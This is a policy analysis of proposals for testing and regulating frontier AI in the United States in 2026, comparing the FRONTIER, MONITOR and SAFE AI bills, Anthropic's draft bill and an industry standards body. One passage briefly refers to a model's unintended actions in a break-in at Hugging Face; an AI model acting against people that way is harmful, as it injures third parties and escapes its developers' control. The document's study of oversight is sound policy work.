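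The six companies in September's White House accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they also promised minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord does not create a mutual auditor, because no company has agreed to stop when another company's model fails.

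### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table draws on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

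| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | The government must approve an advanced model first | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

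The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of these proposals. The version introduced in July covered any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that had trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This definition does not depend on the developer's nationality or on whether the developer publishes its model's weights. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that a company was using only internally.

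The July version would have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Trahan's revision drops the restriction on stronger state laws, but Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original with her, has not formally joined it.

OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act in September. The next day, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for, at a minimum, binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to add stronger rules. The FRONTIER Act would not meet the demand for binding standards. The MONITOR Act goes further by requiring approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues regard as a formal version of what the Trump administration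 already does.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three and the only one with a Republican backer. Its evaluators would test models before internal use and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which could cover an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Such limits would reduce the incentive to race that Gan describes, at least among developers subject to the law.

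Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt models almost immediately. Eighteen months is about three times the lag AISI measured for open-weight models' hacking ability. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, regular testing would start in the middle of 2028, when attackers could probably download models much stronger than those now restricted.

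Using government testers could be quicker than creating a new industry of private ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a similar plan, because only about five companies are at the frontier. If those five released 30 models a year between them and each test took 30 days, the government would be testing two or three models at a time. A well-staffed agency could manage that, but CAISI has been unstable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. If CAISI lacked the staff to run the tests, the requirement would either delay every release or become a formality.

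### Anthropic's own draft

In July Anthropic's Dario Amodei favoured a federal agency that, like the aviation regulator, could block a release immediately, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A draft bill that his company had been circulating in Congress looked much weaker when Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also let evaluators work without a licence and override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

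Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. The second claim is plausible, since in June the government forced Fable 5 off the market within hours without first having to persuade a judge.

Anthropic had reason to want a court involved, since it believed the government had acted against Fable 5 on thin evidence. But a requirement to show imminent catastrophe is a poor fit for staged deployment. The harm from a hacking model may come months after its release and from attackers nobody has identified, so officials could seldom prove it was imminent. For open weights, they would have to win in court before the weights were published. A better procedure would let the regulator impose a short delay immediately and give the company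 a quick appeal.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of tester, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that US brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggested a standards body funded mostly by industry, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. It would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. At first, developers would share those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The rule could apply to open and closed models from any country, but models below the frontier would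 be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, and Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful. Even Sacks, who usually opposes such rules, preferred it to direct government regulation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted a precise timetable for moving from voluntary to mandatory tests, along with independent audits.

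FINRA's own record is a reason for doubt. Kahn cites a former head of enforcement who said its fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year, although a consultancy that advises securities lawyers identified at least 13 firms it thought deserved it. An AI tester that depends on a few companies for its budget could be just as reluctant to fail their most valuable products.

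Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the watchdog running before the end of the year. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By then, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026).

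The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further. These details come from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting.

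The three companies decided to go ahead without government oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, they tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of auditors. The companies had not defined its enforcement powers or decided whether it would run tests itself. Meta and many open-source developers were expected to be outside the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

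Without federal oversight, the plan loses the part of Hassabis's proposal that mattered most for staged deployment, which was the eventual power to keep untested models off the American market. A company whose model failed a test could leave the body and release the model anyway.

In September, Musk suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies test each other's models (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Rivals would look hard for faults and already know how to find them, but they would also have a commercial reason to exaggerate them and could learn each other's secrets. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which having laboratories scrutinize each other was among the least popular ideas, though more respondents supported it than opposed it.

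### How to make membership unavoidable

FINRA can discipline brokers because US law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. Congress could do the same for AI by allowing only tested models onto the American market. As with a safety test for Chinese models, the law would also have to keep out models already released elsewhere.

A simple calculation shows which developers would give in. Suppose a developer earns a share $a$ of its worldwide revenue in the country that requires the test. The test delays the release everywhere by $d$ years, and the model would otherwise sell for $t$ years before something better replaced it. Waiting costs the developer a fraction $d/t$ of the model's total sales, while refusing the test costs it the fraction $a$. It gains by taking the test if

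$$a > \frac{d}{t}.$$

If a model sells for a year, a foreign developer would accept a 30-day test to keep access to the American market if it earned more than about 8 per cent of its revenue there. For a six-month wait, the threshold would be half its revenue. Market access can therefore persuade many foreign companies to accept a short test, but seldom a long delay. It has no effect on developers that don't seek customers, such as a military laboratory or a group of students.

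Congress could also require cloud companies and download sites to refuse untested models. A developer such as Moonshot, which relies on other firms' servers to reach many of its users, would then lose much of its audience if it skipped testing. This requirement would have to come from a law, because an agreement among the cloud companies to refuse a model could violate antitrust law. The Commerce Department could also use chip licences, approving a foreign data centre's licence only if the Chinese developers it served submitted their models for testing. Those developers would then gain something by cooperating, whereas they gain little under the present controls.

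Even compulsory tests achieve little if failing them has no consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wanted developers to have a duty to fix the problems testers find.

### Britain, Australia and the risk of testing alone

The British government argued in December 2026 that a country with its own testing law could lose access to foreign models. Australia made a contrary proposal.

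The calculation above gives the British argument some support. For a model that sells for a year, a country that provides 3 per cent of the developer's revenue is worth a worldwide delay of only about 11 days. If the country demanded 30 days, the developer would do better to leave that market.

However, a developer could take the less drastic step of releasing the model on schedule elsewhere and a month later in the country that requires the test. That country would keep its access but gain little safety, because its hospitals would be waiting for the model while criminals abroad could already use it to attack them. A national law could not cut off access to an open-weight model at all.

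A country without testing laws can still lose access to models. British and Australian customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June because of a decision made in Washington. The EU's rules have not driven away the main American developers, and most of them signed its Code of Practice. However, the EU is a far larger market than Britain or Australia.

Smaller countries would have more influence if they recognised the same test. Five countries that each provide 3 per cent of a developer's revenue would together account for 15 per cent, enough to justify a delay of 55 days. The developer would also need to take one test instead of five. Britain and the United States have some practice in sharing the work, having assessed Kimi K3 together. Altman has proposed a broader US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

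### The designs under the three tests

| Design | Does it bind developers that never agreed? | Does it cover open weights? | Does it reach foreign developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing agreement or mutual auditor | No | Members would not publish frontier weights | Only those that sign |
| FRONTIER Act, July definition | Yes, above $10^{26}$ operations | Yes, above the same threshold | Mainly through their American business |
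| MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Yes | Yes, if publishing weights counts as a release | Mainly through their American business |
| Hassabis's standards body | Only once the tests are mandatory | Yes | Those that want American customers |
| Planned Standards Authority | No | Many open developers start outside it | No known power to do so |

The bills are the strongest proposals in principle, but a threshold based on training computation could miss the releases most likely to end a head start. If Kimi K3 was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its main training run took about $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, less than a fifth of the July threshold. Later training would add to that total, but probably not enough to reach the threshold. A law meant to cover all dangerous models could then apply to Anthropic and OpenAI while exempting K3.

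Hassabis's benchmarks avoid this problem because they measure what a model can do. But he proposes updating them regularly to keep pace with AI, so they could eventually exempt dangerous models that are less capable than the leading ones, as the Seoul definition of a frontier model does. For staged deployment, the threshold should stay at the same level of danger until defenders have repaired enough that models at that level can do little harm.

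None of the five proposals in the table solves the problem of enforcement against a foreign developer with no American business. Moonshot has American users and needs foreign computing power, so a law could put some pressure on it. A developer that used only Chinese chips and had only Chinese customers would be out of reach unless the Chinese government applied the same test.

### Whether common rules entrench the largest firms

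李 reports that some people fear the Standards Authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers who have no part in writing its standards. The three companies behind it are among those that would gain most from keeping new competitors out.

This complaint is weak when it rests on the cost of testing. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H200 chips, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the computing alone costs about $139 million. A $1 million test would add less than 1 per cent, so a company that could afford to train the model could also afford the test. The danger for small firms is that a broad definition covers those that adapt someone else's model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counted the original training run as well as later modifications, so regulators would need to specify which duties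 apply to a start-up that changes a large public model.

Delay is a more serious burden. A company with one product and six months of cash suffers much more from a 30-day wait than Google does. The rule could limit the delay by setting a firm deadline for testers and by exempting a model from the wait if an equally capable one is already available for download.

Large companies could also shape the standards to suit their own products. For example, they might push for standards that accept only hosted monitoring as a safeguard, even for models with no dangerous abilities. Open-weight developers could not meet that requirement. Public criteria, a right of appeal and seats for open-source developers would make this harder. A government tester funded by a levy on large developers' revenue would also make it harder, because companies could not threaten to withdraw the funding.

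As of 2026, the companies already at the frontier have shown more interest in rules they can easily comply with than in rules strict enough to keep smaller competitors out. Zuckerberg and Huang, who run two of the largest companies in the industry, helped stall the White House plan. OpenAI supported a bill without binding federal standards, and Anthropic circulated one that critics thought was even weaker.
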